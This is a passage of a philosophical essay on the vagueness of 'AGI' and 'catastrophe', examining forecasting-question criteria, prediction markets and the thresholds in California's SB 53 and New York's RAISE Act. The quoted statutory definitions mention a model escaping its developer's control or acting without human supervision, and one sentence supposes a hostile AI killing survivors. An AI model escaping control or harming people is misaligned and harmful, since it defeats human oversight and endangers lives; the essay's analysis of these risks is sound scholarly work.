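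So learning probably explains most of what happened with chess, and contextualism is better suited to explaining smaller, quicker changes. A manager who says over lunch that her new assistant program is "basically AGI" may deny it an hour later when a colleague asks whether it can run a department alone, even though she has learned nothing in between and the word hasn't changed.

### Ellipsis and disagreement

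Jason Stanley argued against contextualism on grammatical grounds. If "AGI" shifts its reference with context as "now" does, it should behave like "now" in shortened sentences. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both people must be tired at the same time, even if the speaker pauses before mentioning Jill, because the omitted words can't refer to a new time. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, therefore restated the heap paradox with the vague word used only once. An AI version would be "If this model is not AGI, then the next isn't either, and if that one isn't, then the one after isn't," and so on. The reference of "AGI" can't shift between steps, yet the argument is as tempting as before.

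Raffman replied that vague words don't work like "now". In "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard changes halfway, although the speaker says "big" only once. This is a good reply, but elephants and fleas call for different standards because they are different kinds of thing, and two neighbouring AI models are not. On another view, which Åkerman calls non-indexical contextualism, "AGI" expresses the same content throughout, and context affects only which things that content is true of. Fara's theory works much like this. This approach avoids the objection about grammar, but it makes the truth of what someone said depend on interests that are not mentioned in the sentence.

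Åkerman objects more generally that an epistemicist or a supervaluationist can accept Raffman's explanation of why people find each step convincing, which is that they see the similarity and are inclined to judge alike. This explains what people say, but showing that what they say is true each time takes a further argument, because a speaker who must answer about a borderline case can give an acceptable answer that isn't true.

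Huang and Marcus also seemed to disagree. But if each spoke truly by his own standard, they contradicted each other no more than two people on the phone who say "it's raining here" and "it isn't here". Contextualists can reply that the two men were in one public conversation and were arguing about which standard it should use, as parents do when they discuss whether a child is "old enough" to walk to school alone. This explains part of the dispute, but Marcus also objected that Huang had offered no evidence, which makes sense only if evidence could bear on Huang's claim.

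### Written in 2020, settled in 2030

A forecasting question from 2020 might read only "Will AGI exist by 1 January 2030?", with no criteria. For a contextualist, readers need to know which context to interpret it in, just as they need to know when a shop's "back in an hour" note was written. There are at least three candidates: the author's context in 2020, each forecaster's on the day of the forecast, and that of the person who settles the question in 2030.

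Versions of contextualism differ on what makes an answer correct. On Shapiro's, if the best system of 2030 is a borderline case of AGI, whoever settles the question may answer either way, and the answer becomes correct for that conversation. On Raffman's original version, the correct answer may depend on which systems the person has just been looking at. On Fara's, it depends on someone's interests, and forecasters who cared about jobs may have had different interests from the start than those who cared about safety.

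The choice of standard can make a large difference to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 sees a 60% chance that some system will meet the 2020 standard for "AGI" by 2030 but, because she expects standards to rise, only a 25% chance that one will meet the 2030 standard. She should answer 60% if the question uses the 2020 standard and 25% if it uses the 2030 standard. If the question resolves No under the 2030 standard, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the second about 0.06, even though both draw on the same knowledge of AI. Similarly, a falling average forecast on such a question could mean that progress had slowed, or only that forecasters had noticed the standard rising.

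Adding "by the standards of 2020" would help, but whoever settles the question would have to reconstruct what people meant ten years earlier, and would still find borderline cases. Writing a test into the question keeps the standard fixed, but any mistake in the test remains too. If someone in 1958 had asked whether a machine would think by the year 2000, and had chosen victory over the world chess champion as the test, the answer would have been Yes in May 1997.

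## Deaths and dollars: where laws and surveys draw the line for catastrophe

Legislators who regulate AI have likewise written numbers into their definitions of catastrophe. California sets thresholds in deaths and dollars, and New York has adopted the same figures. OpenAI uses two very different sets of figures in two documents, and a well-known forecasting tournament uses a far higher threshold than any of these.

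### The definitions now in use

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Money counts too, if there is "more than one billion dollars" of "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

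- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition almost word for word, and adds that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. The law firm Wiley confirms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this wording is final and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

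OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, defines "severe harm" in a footnote as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe, covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. It notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

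The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Today that would be over 800 million people.

In an invented incident, a criminal gang uses an AI model to attack a hospital group's computer network and leaves it to work alone. The model shuts the network down for three days. Seventy patients die and the damage comes to $800 million. Investigators find other causes: the hospitals had not updated their software for two years, the backup system failed, and managers were slow to send ambulances elsewhere.

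| Definition | People | Money | Does the incident reach the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" | Yes, by deaths |
| RAISE Act as amended | the same, "more than fifty people" | the same | Yes, by deaths |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | "greater than 50 fatalities" | $1 billion | Yes, by deaths |
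| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | "thousands of people" dead or gravely injured | "hundreds of billions of dollars" | No |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | a tenth of humanity within five years | none | No |
| *History:* SB 53, earlier draft | more than 100 deaths | $1 billion | No |
| *History:* RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | No |
| *History:* Preparedness Framework, beta version | "severe harm or death of many individuals" | "hundreds of billions of dollars" | It depends on "many" |

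The first historical row comes from a California State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis already gives the figure of 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the old New York figure, and the last row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

OpenAI treats the hospital attack differently in its two current documents without contradicting itself, because the documents have different purposes. One covers the company's legal duties, and the other defines which dangers are large enough to hold back a model. OpenAI explains in the second that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

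### Was the attack catastrophic in the ordinary sense?

None of this determines whether the attack was catastrophic in the ordinary sense of the word. It obviously was for the hospital group, but suppose it was a borderline case of a catastrophe for the country.

A supervaluationist would look for admissible ways of making "catastrophe" exact. Lines at 50 and at 100 deaths both seem admissible, so "the attack was a catastrophe" is neither true nor false. A line at a tenth of humanity is not admissible, because it would exclude the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the people then alive. Anyone who denied that the war was a catastrophe would not understand the word. SB 53's definition does not match the ordinary word. If a model in pharmacy software miscalculated doses and killed 5,000 people over a year, it would probably have done none of the three things the definition lists, so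 the law would not count this as a "catastrophic risk" even though people would ordinarily call it a catastrophe.

Epistemicists think "catastrophic" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, but they don't have to treat California's figure of 50 deaths as a guess at it. When legislators lowered the figure from 100 to 50 in 2025, they were not correcting a mistake about English, and an attack with 70 deaths did not become more catastrophic in the ordinary sense.

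A contextualist can explain why a hospital manager and a researcher who studies human extinction might disagree about whether an attack was catastrophic and both be right. One person might even call the attack catastrophic at a funeral and "not a catastrophic event" at a conference on pandemics. Degree theorists would say that the attack was catastrophic to some degree, and they need a function that assigns the degree.

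A judge applying SB 53 could ignore all four theories. The law's definitions begin "For purposes of this chapter", so its threshold of more than 50 deaths replaces the ordinary boundary only in that law, like the basketball coach's minimum height. The legislators chose that threshold rather than discovering where catastrophes begin, and a journalist can call a disaster with 30 deaths catastrophic without making a legal error.

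People hear "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, even when a statute defines it differently. After an attack with 45 deaths, a company could announce that "no catastrophic risk materialised" and be correct under the statute, but most of its audience would think it was playing down the deaths. Both state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that relied on the definition in a press release might still break the law.

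### Why lawmakers choose a line they cannot justify exactly

No argument shows that the figure should be 50 and not 48 or 55. US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended such lines in a 1928 dissent. He argued that the law has to fix a point somewhere between night and day, or between childhood and maturity. Any such point seems arbitrary when looked at alone, and could nearly as well be a little to one side, but he thought judges should accept it unless it is very far from any reasonable mark.

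The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott examined the alternative in *Vagueness in Law* (2000). A British statute of 1994 let the police stop open-air parties whose music was likely to cause serious distress to local people. Endicott imagined a million organisers, each playing music imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The court has to convict the first and acquit the last, so somewhere it will treat two organisers differently although nobody could hear the difference between their parties. A decibel limit would have the same effect, but organisers could find out beforehand where the line was.

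Leaving the word vague moves arbitrary differences from the statute to the courtroom, where nobody can predict them. But Endicott does not think laws should always be exact, and in a later essay he uses the crime of child neglect as an example. Legislators could set an age below which nobody may leave a child alone, but that rule would punish careful parents of sensible children and excuse careless parents of older ones. A vague rule against exposing children to unnecessary suffering is often less arbitrary, because it lets a court consider the circumstances that matter.

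SB 53 mostly imposes a duty to report, and a numerical threshold has clear advantages for that purpose. A company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office, and in New York it will have 72 hours. An engineer can check a casualty count against a threshold of 50 within three days. She would struggle to decide in that time whether an event was grave enough to count as a national catastrophe, and her employer would have a reason to hope that it was not.

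A fixed threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. Suppose terrorists use a model's help to release a nerve agent, and no one is seriously hurt apart from those killed. The developer must report the attack if 51 people die but probably need not if 49 do, even though the model gave the same help and the next attack could be far worse. Even lawyers' summaries are imprecise about the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives it as "50 or more people", and Davis Wright Tremaine writes "50+ deaths", but an attack with exactly 50 victims does not meet the law's threshold of "more than 50".

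The two states have reduced this problem in a couple of ways. Under other parts of their definition of a critical safety incident, one death or injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from the theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. The consequences are also modest. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time. The exact place of a line matters much less when it decides only who has to fill in a form than when it decides who goes to prison. Legislators can also set the line lower than they think necessary. If they think officials need to know about attacks with 100 deaths, a line at 50 brings in some unnecessary reports but misses few important ones.

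California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the figure of 50 has no regular review.

### A scale instead of a line

A degree theorist could replace the line with a function from harm to a degree of catastrophe between 0 and 1. Disasters range from a handful of deaths to millions, so if the degree rose by the same amount with each death, the first thousand deaths would barely change it. For example, the degree could instead rise by a third with every tenfold increase in deaths, from 0 at 10 deaths to 1 at 10,000. For *d* deaths in that range, the degree is (log₁₀ *d* − 1) / 3. An event with 49 deaths has a degree of 0.230, and one with 51 has a degree of 0.236. The seventy deaths in the hospitals have a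 degree of 0.28.

This leaves out the $800 million. Including it requires deciding how much money is as bad as one death. The laws imply an answer, although legislators may never have meant to give one. If 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally catastrophic, a death is worth $20 million. The earlier draft had 100 deaths and the same $1 billion, which made a death worth $10 million, so legislators doubled the implied value of a life by halving the number of deaths. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the value is $100 million.

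The next table converts the damage into deaths at each of these rates, adds the actual deaths and applies the function.

| Incident | $10 million a death | $20 million a death | $100 million a death | Over SB 53's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack: 70 deaths, $800 million | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 45 deaths, $950 million | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.25 | No |
| 51 deaths, no damage | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Yes |
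| No deaths, $2 billion | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 | Yes |

The second and third rows show a defect in SB 53 that is unrelated to vagueness and that the graded scale corrects. Because the law joins its two thresholds with "or", an event that falls just short of both does not count, even when it is worse at every one of these rates than an event that barely passes on deaths.

But the fourth row shows that the scale depends on the exchange rate between deaths and dollars. The purely financial disaster is worse than the hospital attack at $10 million a death and much less bad at $100 million. Government economists put a value on reducing the risk of death when they judge road schemes and safety rules, and in the United States it is somewhat over $10 million per life saved. But that figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, which doesn't show that a company's loss of $2 billion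 in data is as bad as 200 deaths. Someone who rejects any exchange rate can still rank the hospital attack above the event with 51 deaths and no damage, because the attack is worse in both respects, but cannot rank the attack against the purely financial disaster.

The end points of the scale are also arbitrary. Starting at 5 deaths instead of 10 would raise the hospital attack's score, on deaths alone, from 0.28 to about 0.35. An arbitrary end point does less harm than an arbitrary line, because moving it slightly changes the score only slightly. A legislature could use such a scale to set fines, but hardly to impose a duty to report, since a company either files a report or does not.

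### How the threshold changes the reported risk

The choice of line matters most in surveys, because people often repeat the percentage without the definition. In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability by 2100 of a catastrophe, defined as a tenth of humanity dying, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The institute published the medians in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The superforecasters had excellent records on earlier questions, and for estimates about a single cause, the experts were specialists in that cause.

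| By 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are out of date as estimates of the danger from AI. They are still good evidence of how much the choice of threshold changes an estimate. A newspaper could have reported in 2023 that experts saw a 20% chance of global catastrophe this century, or a 6% chance, and both numbers would have come from the same people on the same day.

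The choice of threshold can change which danger looks worse. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This makes sense, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions and leave billions alive, whereas a hostile AI system might have a reason to kill the survivors. A government that wanted to spend money on the larger risk would first have to choose a threshold.

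Nobody in the tournament forecast the probability of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. If the threshold were 50 deaths from any cause, the probability would be practically 100%, because individual shipwrecks, floods and bombings pass it every year. The probability of an AI-caused event passing that threshold by 2100 must be at least as high as the 2.1% or 12% in the table, and is presumably far higher. Someone who hears that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 12% learns very little unless she knows how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

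The tournament's exact lines also produce some odd classifications. If the only people left alive were 4,000 islanders, humanity would count as extinct under the organisers' rule. An epidemic that killed 9% of humanity would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. This is not a problem for forecasters who read the rules, but they could not infer these classifications from the words "catastrophe" and "extinction" alone.

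### What the numbers leave vague

Legislators chose the number 50, but the count depends on what "serious injury", "single incident" and "materially contribute" mean, and neither law defines them.

The last is the hardest to apply in the hospital case. The model broke into the network, but the attack would have failed if the hospitals had updated their software, and fewer people would have died with a working backup. One test is whether the deaths would have happened without the model. If the gang would otherwise have used an older program and shut the network for two days instead of three, some of them would have. Contributions can also be very small. A sorites series could run from a model that only corrected the spelling in the ransom note, which did not materially contribute, to one that planned and carried out the attack, which did, with a slightly more useful suggestion at each step.

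The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts California's phrase with the stricter one in an earlier version of the New York bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York now uses California's phrase. Its law also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible, so the company could blame the hospitals' neglect.

This vagueness affects the death count. Suppose that 12 of the 70 patients were already dying and lost only a few days, and that 10 others died in ambulances because a manager ignored the emergency plan. If the model materially contributed to all the deaths, the count is 70. It is 58 without the patients who were already dying and 48 without either group, which puts the attack below the threshold.

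"Single incident" is hard to apply when the harm comes from a series of related events. If the gang had attacked four hospital groups over three weeks and caused $300 million of damage at each, the attacks could count as one incident costing $1.2 billion or as four that each fall well short of the threshold. Insurers fought over the same question after two planes hit the World Trade Center in 2001, because the policies paid up to about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". In 2004 one jury found that most of a first group of insurers had agreed to a wording that made the attacks a single occurrence. A second jury, considering insurers whose policies did not define the word, found two. The wording of SB 53 is also ambiguous, because "arising from a single incident" could apply only to the property damage or to the deaths as well.

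Injuries matter when the deaths alone don't reach the threshold. If 30 patients had died and 25 others had suffered lasting harm, the total of 55 would exceed the threshold in both states. OpenAI's document written to comply with the two laws gives a threshold for deaths only, so this outcome would fall below it, although OpenAI presents that figure as an example of the risks it covers. A court could borrow a definition of serious injury from elsewhere in Californian law, such as the penal code's list for "serious bodily injury", which includes concussion and broken bones. Under that definition, a patient who fell in a dark corridor and broke a wrist would count towards a catastrophe, but one whose depression returned after three days without medicine might not.

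## Written criteria for AGI forecasts, and the vagueness left in them

Forecasters, like legislators, usually replace a vague word with something easier to check. They have replaced "AGI" with lists of tests, an announcement by OpenAI, and a vote among experts. These criteria settle many cases that "AGI" leaves open, but they have borderline cases of their own.

### Lists of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the date of AGI. The older one opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It required a single system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

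- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

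The question, written by the user Anthony, is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The new title did not affect which machines qualify, but a change in the rules did. Originally, the system had to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but copies of the question from 2026 no longer include this limit. A language model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten, so the old limit would have excluded most of the models people were making forecasts about.

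Nobody is likely to argue about 24 rooms or 100 hours, but people could argue about "reliably" and "of the type". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, last held in 2019, which in some years gave its judges 25 minutes. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test only with instructions to write like a teenager. It is unclear whether a five-minute game is a test of the Loebner type, and whether a model that needs such instructions passes "reliably". Running the experiment again would not settle either question, since we already know how GPT-4.5 did.

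People also disagree about which test is the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is the Turing test, because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the machine fail. By February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game remained. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the game and the requirement that the system be "unified".

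The requirement that the system be unified rules out a set of specialised programs "cobbled together" for the tests. But OpenAI called GPT-5 a unified system when it launched in 2025, although it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. A router between two similar language models probably counts as unified, while a router between a chatbot and a program built only for Atari games probably does not. A language model that writes its own game-playing program when asked to play falls somewhere between these two cases.

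Metaculus opened the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), that August. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges trying to expose the machine. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, answer exam questions across many subjects with 90% accuracy, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

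The criteria copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* accept a single demonstration of the robot's ability, or a "sufficiently similar" one. They also accept a similar Turing test, as long as it is well designed "to the estimation of Metaculus Admins". Suppose a robot assembles a model aeroplane with half as many parts as the specified model, and a technician twice picks up a screw it has dropped. Whether the robot worked "autonomously", whether the result was "satisfactory", and whether the aeroplane was similar enough are separate vague questions that the wording does not settle.

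The rules of this question have changed too. An older version, still reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75% on every subject as well as the 90% average. The March 2026 copy requires only the average, so a system that averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject would pass the newer version and fail the older. Because the Manifold market also promises to settle by the same criteria as Metaculus, its traders could reasonably expect either answer. This is ambiguity rather than vagueness, since the market's author could resolve it by stating which version applies.

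An exact list of criteria can still list the wrong things. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the first machine to meet the harder list will be general enough for the market's creator to feel comfortable calling it AGI. Its handful of traders, betting play money, put the chance that the list is too weak at 76%. The list removes the vagueness from the Metaculus question, but the vagueness returns in the Manifold market, which depends on what its creator feels comfortable calling AGI.

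### A forecast that moved later while models improved

In early 2020, the median forecast for the easier question was 2050. By the time The Decoder wrote about the question a few years later, the median had fallen to January 2026. It then moved later again, although new models kept taking the lead every couple of months.

| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
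| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" behind a forecast and vote on them, but these explain little. On the easier question in October 2025, the top factor was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI enrolling at art school in Vienna, with 22. On the harder question in March 2026, the war had 84 votes and strong American regulation had 52. The pages label both as making AGI come earlier, which is presumably a mistake. Even if both are counted as delaying AGI, neither had happened, so neither is much of a reason for a fourteen-month delay.

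The passing of time is a better explanation. In August 2025, according to Metaculus, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three-quarters before 5 June 2030. When January passed and the question was still unresolved, a forecaster with exactly those views had to drop the first 25% and scale up the rest. Her new median would be the date by which she had originally expected a 62.5% chance, halfway in probability between the old median and the old upper quartile. If her probability was spread evenly between them, that is about November 2028. The forecast would therefore have moved into 2028 without any bad news about AI.

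The actual Metaculus median in June 2026 was a few months earlier than that. Better models may therefore have made the forecast earlier while the passage of time made it later. This inference is rough, because the published median combines many people's forecasts and some of them never update theirs.

By October 2026 the median was back in 2027, after the release of Astra and the claims made for it. The lower quartile in the copy on Metaculus is 23 September 2026, which had already passed although the question was still open. This is possible because, under the original rules, the date that counts is the day somebody first publicly describes a system that judges later accept. A forecaster can therefore believe that the event has happened but the ruling has yet to come. Old forecasts that nobody has updated probably account for part of that quarter of the probability, but some of it must reflect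 uncertainty about the criteria or about untested abilities rather than about the future of AI.

Other questions on the site depend on these dates. Forecasters there give a 1% chance that people will be extinct "five years after AGI", and expect about 40% of Americans to be in work by then. If nobody can say when the five years began, the answer to the extinction question will probably be the same for any plausible starting date, but the employment rate could differ a good deal.

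### An announcement

Betting sites have tried to avoid defining AGI by asking people to bet on what OpenAI will announce. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules and gives the market's estimate on 3 June as 12%. Kalshi's similar contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". In April, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed Kalshi's estimates as 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

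It is usually clear whether a company has announced something. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and easily resolved the question as No. Brockman's remark of September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there," is harder to classify.

A trader who had bet on Yes could argue that the company's president, speaking at the company's own launch, clearly counts as an official representative. A trader who had bet on No could reply that people say "for me personally" when they are not speaking for their employer. The remark had evidently not settled the matter, because four days later the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still presented an OpenAI announcement before 2027 as something for bettors to predict.

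Polymarket's rules add a difficulty by naming two kinds of evidence. The primary source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" will also be used. The rules do not specify which source takes precedence if newspapers agree that Brockman has declared AGI but OpenAI's website has no such announcement. ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of prediction-market contracts, gave this one a C for that reason.

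On Polymarket, approved users propose an outcome, and others can challenge it by putting up money. If the challenges continue, the holders of a digital token vote. The vote decides who gets paid, but it would be odd to say that the voters discovered whether "I do think we're there" was an announcement.

A small change of wording would have helped. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive" and named Brockman as an example, so it would probably have resolved YES if he had made his remark a year earlier. But "claim" is still vague. Remarks could range from a press release through "we're there" and "we're basically there" to a shrug, with no exact point at which they stop being claims.

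The announcement contracts can be settled even when a machine is a borderline case of AGI. They pay out if OpenAI announces that a mediocre chatbot is AGI, and they don't if it builds a superhuman system and keeps quiet. The 12% is therefore an estimate of the chance that OpenAI announces AGI by the end of the year, not the chance that AGI exists by then. One commenter on the Manifold market thought OpenAI would need $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and another replied that "they just have to claim it".

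### A vote among experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on catastrophes, also surveys a standing panel of experts on AI. One of its questions is whether most of the panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

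Anyone can count the votes of a panel. A vote also draws on many people's judgment instead of one company's, and panellists can use whatever they have learned by then, whereas a list of tests from 2020 can't take later knowledge into account. But the definition still leaves room for disagreement. Panellists would probably disagree, for example, about whether primary school teaching is mainly non-physical and what a 90th-percentile teacher does. If a system beat the professionals in every other occupation, the verdict on AGI could depend on how many panellists considered primary school teaching physical work.

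The count is not perfectly exact either. If 46 of 100 panellists vote yes, 44 vote no and 10 abstain, the yes votes are a majority of the votes cast but not of the whole panel.

With a borderline system, how soon "most" panellists agree also depends partly on how often they are surveyed, and a majority in 2046 might be gone in 2047. Suppose opinion stays divided for years, and each of 100 panellists has a 45% chance of saying yes in any one survey. A single survey then produces a majority for AGI about 13% of the time. If the answers varied independently from year to year, five annual surveys would produce at least one majority about half the time. Real panellists are more consistent than that, so the effect would be smaller.

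### When "borderline" is itself borderline

The problems so far come from ordinary vague words in the criteria, such as "reliably", "similar" and "announces". These words are not specific to AGI, and a patient author could replace any of them with a number. Higher-order vagueness is a separate problem about where the borderline cases of a single word begin and end, and it would remain even if that word were the only vague one in the language.

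Philosophers call a system a borderline case of AGI if it is neither definitely AGI nor definitely not AGI. Take a series of twenty models in which the first is clearly not AGI, the last clearly is, and each is slightly better than the one before. Suppose somebody sorts them into three groups, with models 8 to 15 in the middle as borderline. This replaces one sharp boundary with two, one between models 7 and 8 and the other between models 15 and 16. If it is hard to believe that one small step turns a non-AGI into an AGI, it is just as hard to believe that one small step turns a definite non-AGI into a borderline case, or a borderline case into a definite AGI.

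A natural reply is that the edges of the middle group are blurred as well. Some models are then borderline cases of "definitely AGI", meaning they are neither definitely definitely AGI nor definitely not definitely AGI. The group of second-order borderline cases also seems to have no sharp edges, which leads to a third order, and so on without end.

Forecasting sites face a practical version of this problem. Under the original Metaculus rules, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on whether a system qualifies, but only "in case of contention". Someone therefore has to judge when a case is no longer clear enough to settle without a vote. A single complaint in the comments presumably wouldn't count as contention, but two hundred would. Metaculus can also annul a question whose outcome is too unclear to settle, so its staff have to distinguish unclear outcomes from merely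 difficult ones.

### Three paradoxes

Crispin Wright's *Is Higher-Order Vagueness Coherent?* (1992) argues that blurred edges lead straight back to a sorites paradox. He needs two assumptions. One expresses the idea that "definitely AGI" is vague: in the series, a model that is definitely not definitely AGI never comes immediately before one that is definitely definitely AGI. The other is that whatever follows from definite truths is itself definite, so that if something is definitely so, it is also definitely definitely so. The argument then runs:

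- Model 1 is definitely not definitely AGI.
- Suppose that model 2 is definitely AGI. It is then definitely definitely AGI, and it comes straight after a model that is definitely not definitely AGI, which the first assumption forbids.
- So model 2 is not definitely AGI. As this follows from definite truths, model 2 is definitely not definitely AGI.
- The same reasoning applies to model 3, then to model 4, and finally to model 20.

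The conclusion is that model 20 is not definitely AGI, although it was chosen because it clearly is. With a long enough series, the same reasoning rules out definite cases of any vague term. Calling some cases "borderline" doesn't resolve the original paradox, because the paradox recurs for "definitely AGI".

Delia Graff Fara gave a version in 2003 aimed at supervaluationists. It assumes a gap at every order and uses the inference from "this is AGI" to "this is definitely AGI", which is valid if truth is supertruth. Model 1 is definitely not AGI, so model 2 is not definitely AGI. By the inference, model 2 is then definitely not definitely AGI, so model 3 is not definitely definitely AGI. Repeating these steps up to model 20 gives "model 20 is not definitely … definitely AGI", with nineteen "definitely"s. But model 20 *is* AGI, so the inference lets us put as many "definitely"s in front of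 "AGI" as we like. These results contradict each other, so if the inference is valid, a series of twenty models cannot have a gap at every order.

Kit Fine's *The Impossibility of Vagueness* (2008) is more general and more alarming. Fine considers every possible description of the whole series, including those that repeat "borderline" any number of times, as in "borderline borderline". He argues that no consistent description can both respect the clear cases at the two ends and exclude every sharp division between neighbours. If so, we cannot coherently say that the series has no sharp division, whatever word we choose for the middle group.

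### Which assumption to give up

Epistemicists can answer these arguments most easily, because for them "definitely" means roughly "knowably". In the earlier example with a hidden cutoff of 70 and a margin of 4 points, a system that scores 75 is definitely AGI but not definitely definitely AGI, so Wright's second assumption fails. Fara's inference fails because plenty of truths are unknown. Each added "definitely" raises the required score by 4 points, so even a perfect score of 100 supports only seven of them, since an eighth would require 102. That limit sounds odd, but few people have strong intuitions about a sentence with eight "definitely"s in it. The reply does depend on a sharp line at 70, which epistemicists already accept.

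A supervaluationist's response to these arguments depends largely on how they treat the inference from "AGI" to "definitely AGI". Some have redefined validity so that the inference fails, which blocks Fara's argument at the start. Keefe keeps the inference but restricts rules such as reductio, which Wright's second step uses. Richard Heck pointed out in 1993 that someone who introduces "definitely" partway through such a step cannot take reductio for granted.

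Supervaluationists also have to explain how "definitely AGI" can be vague. They usually answer that "admissible" is itself vague. Suppose a 60% cutoff is admissible on a generous reading of "admissible" but not on a strict one. A system that scores 55% and passes every cutoff that is admissible on the strict reading is then definitely AGI on that reading but not on the generous one. This account is coherent if one accepts, as Keefe does, that the theory itself is stated in vague language.

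Degree theorists would most naturally read "definitely AGI" as "AGI to degree 1". On the strict function from earlier, a system reaches degree 1 at a score of 100% and has a degree above 0 as soon as its score passes 50%. Both boundaries are exact, so Wright's first assumption is false and the paradox disappears, but vague words seem to lack such sharp boundaries. Smith answers that many functions fit our usage equally well and none is the right one. That makes the boundaries less sharp but leaves open which functions fit well enough.

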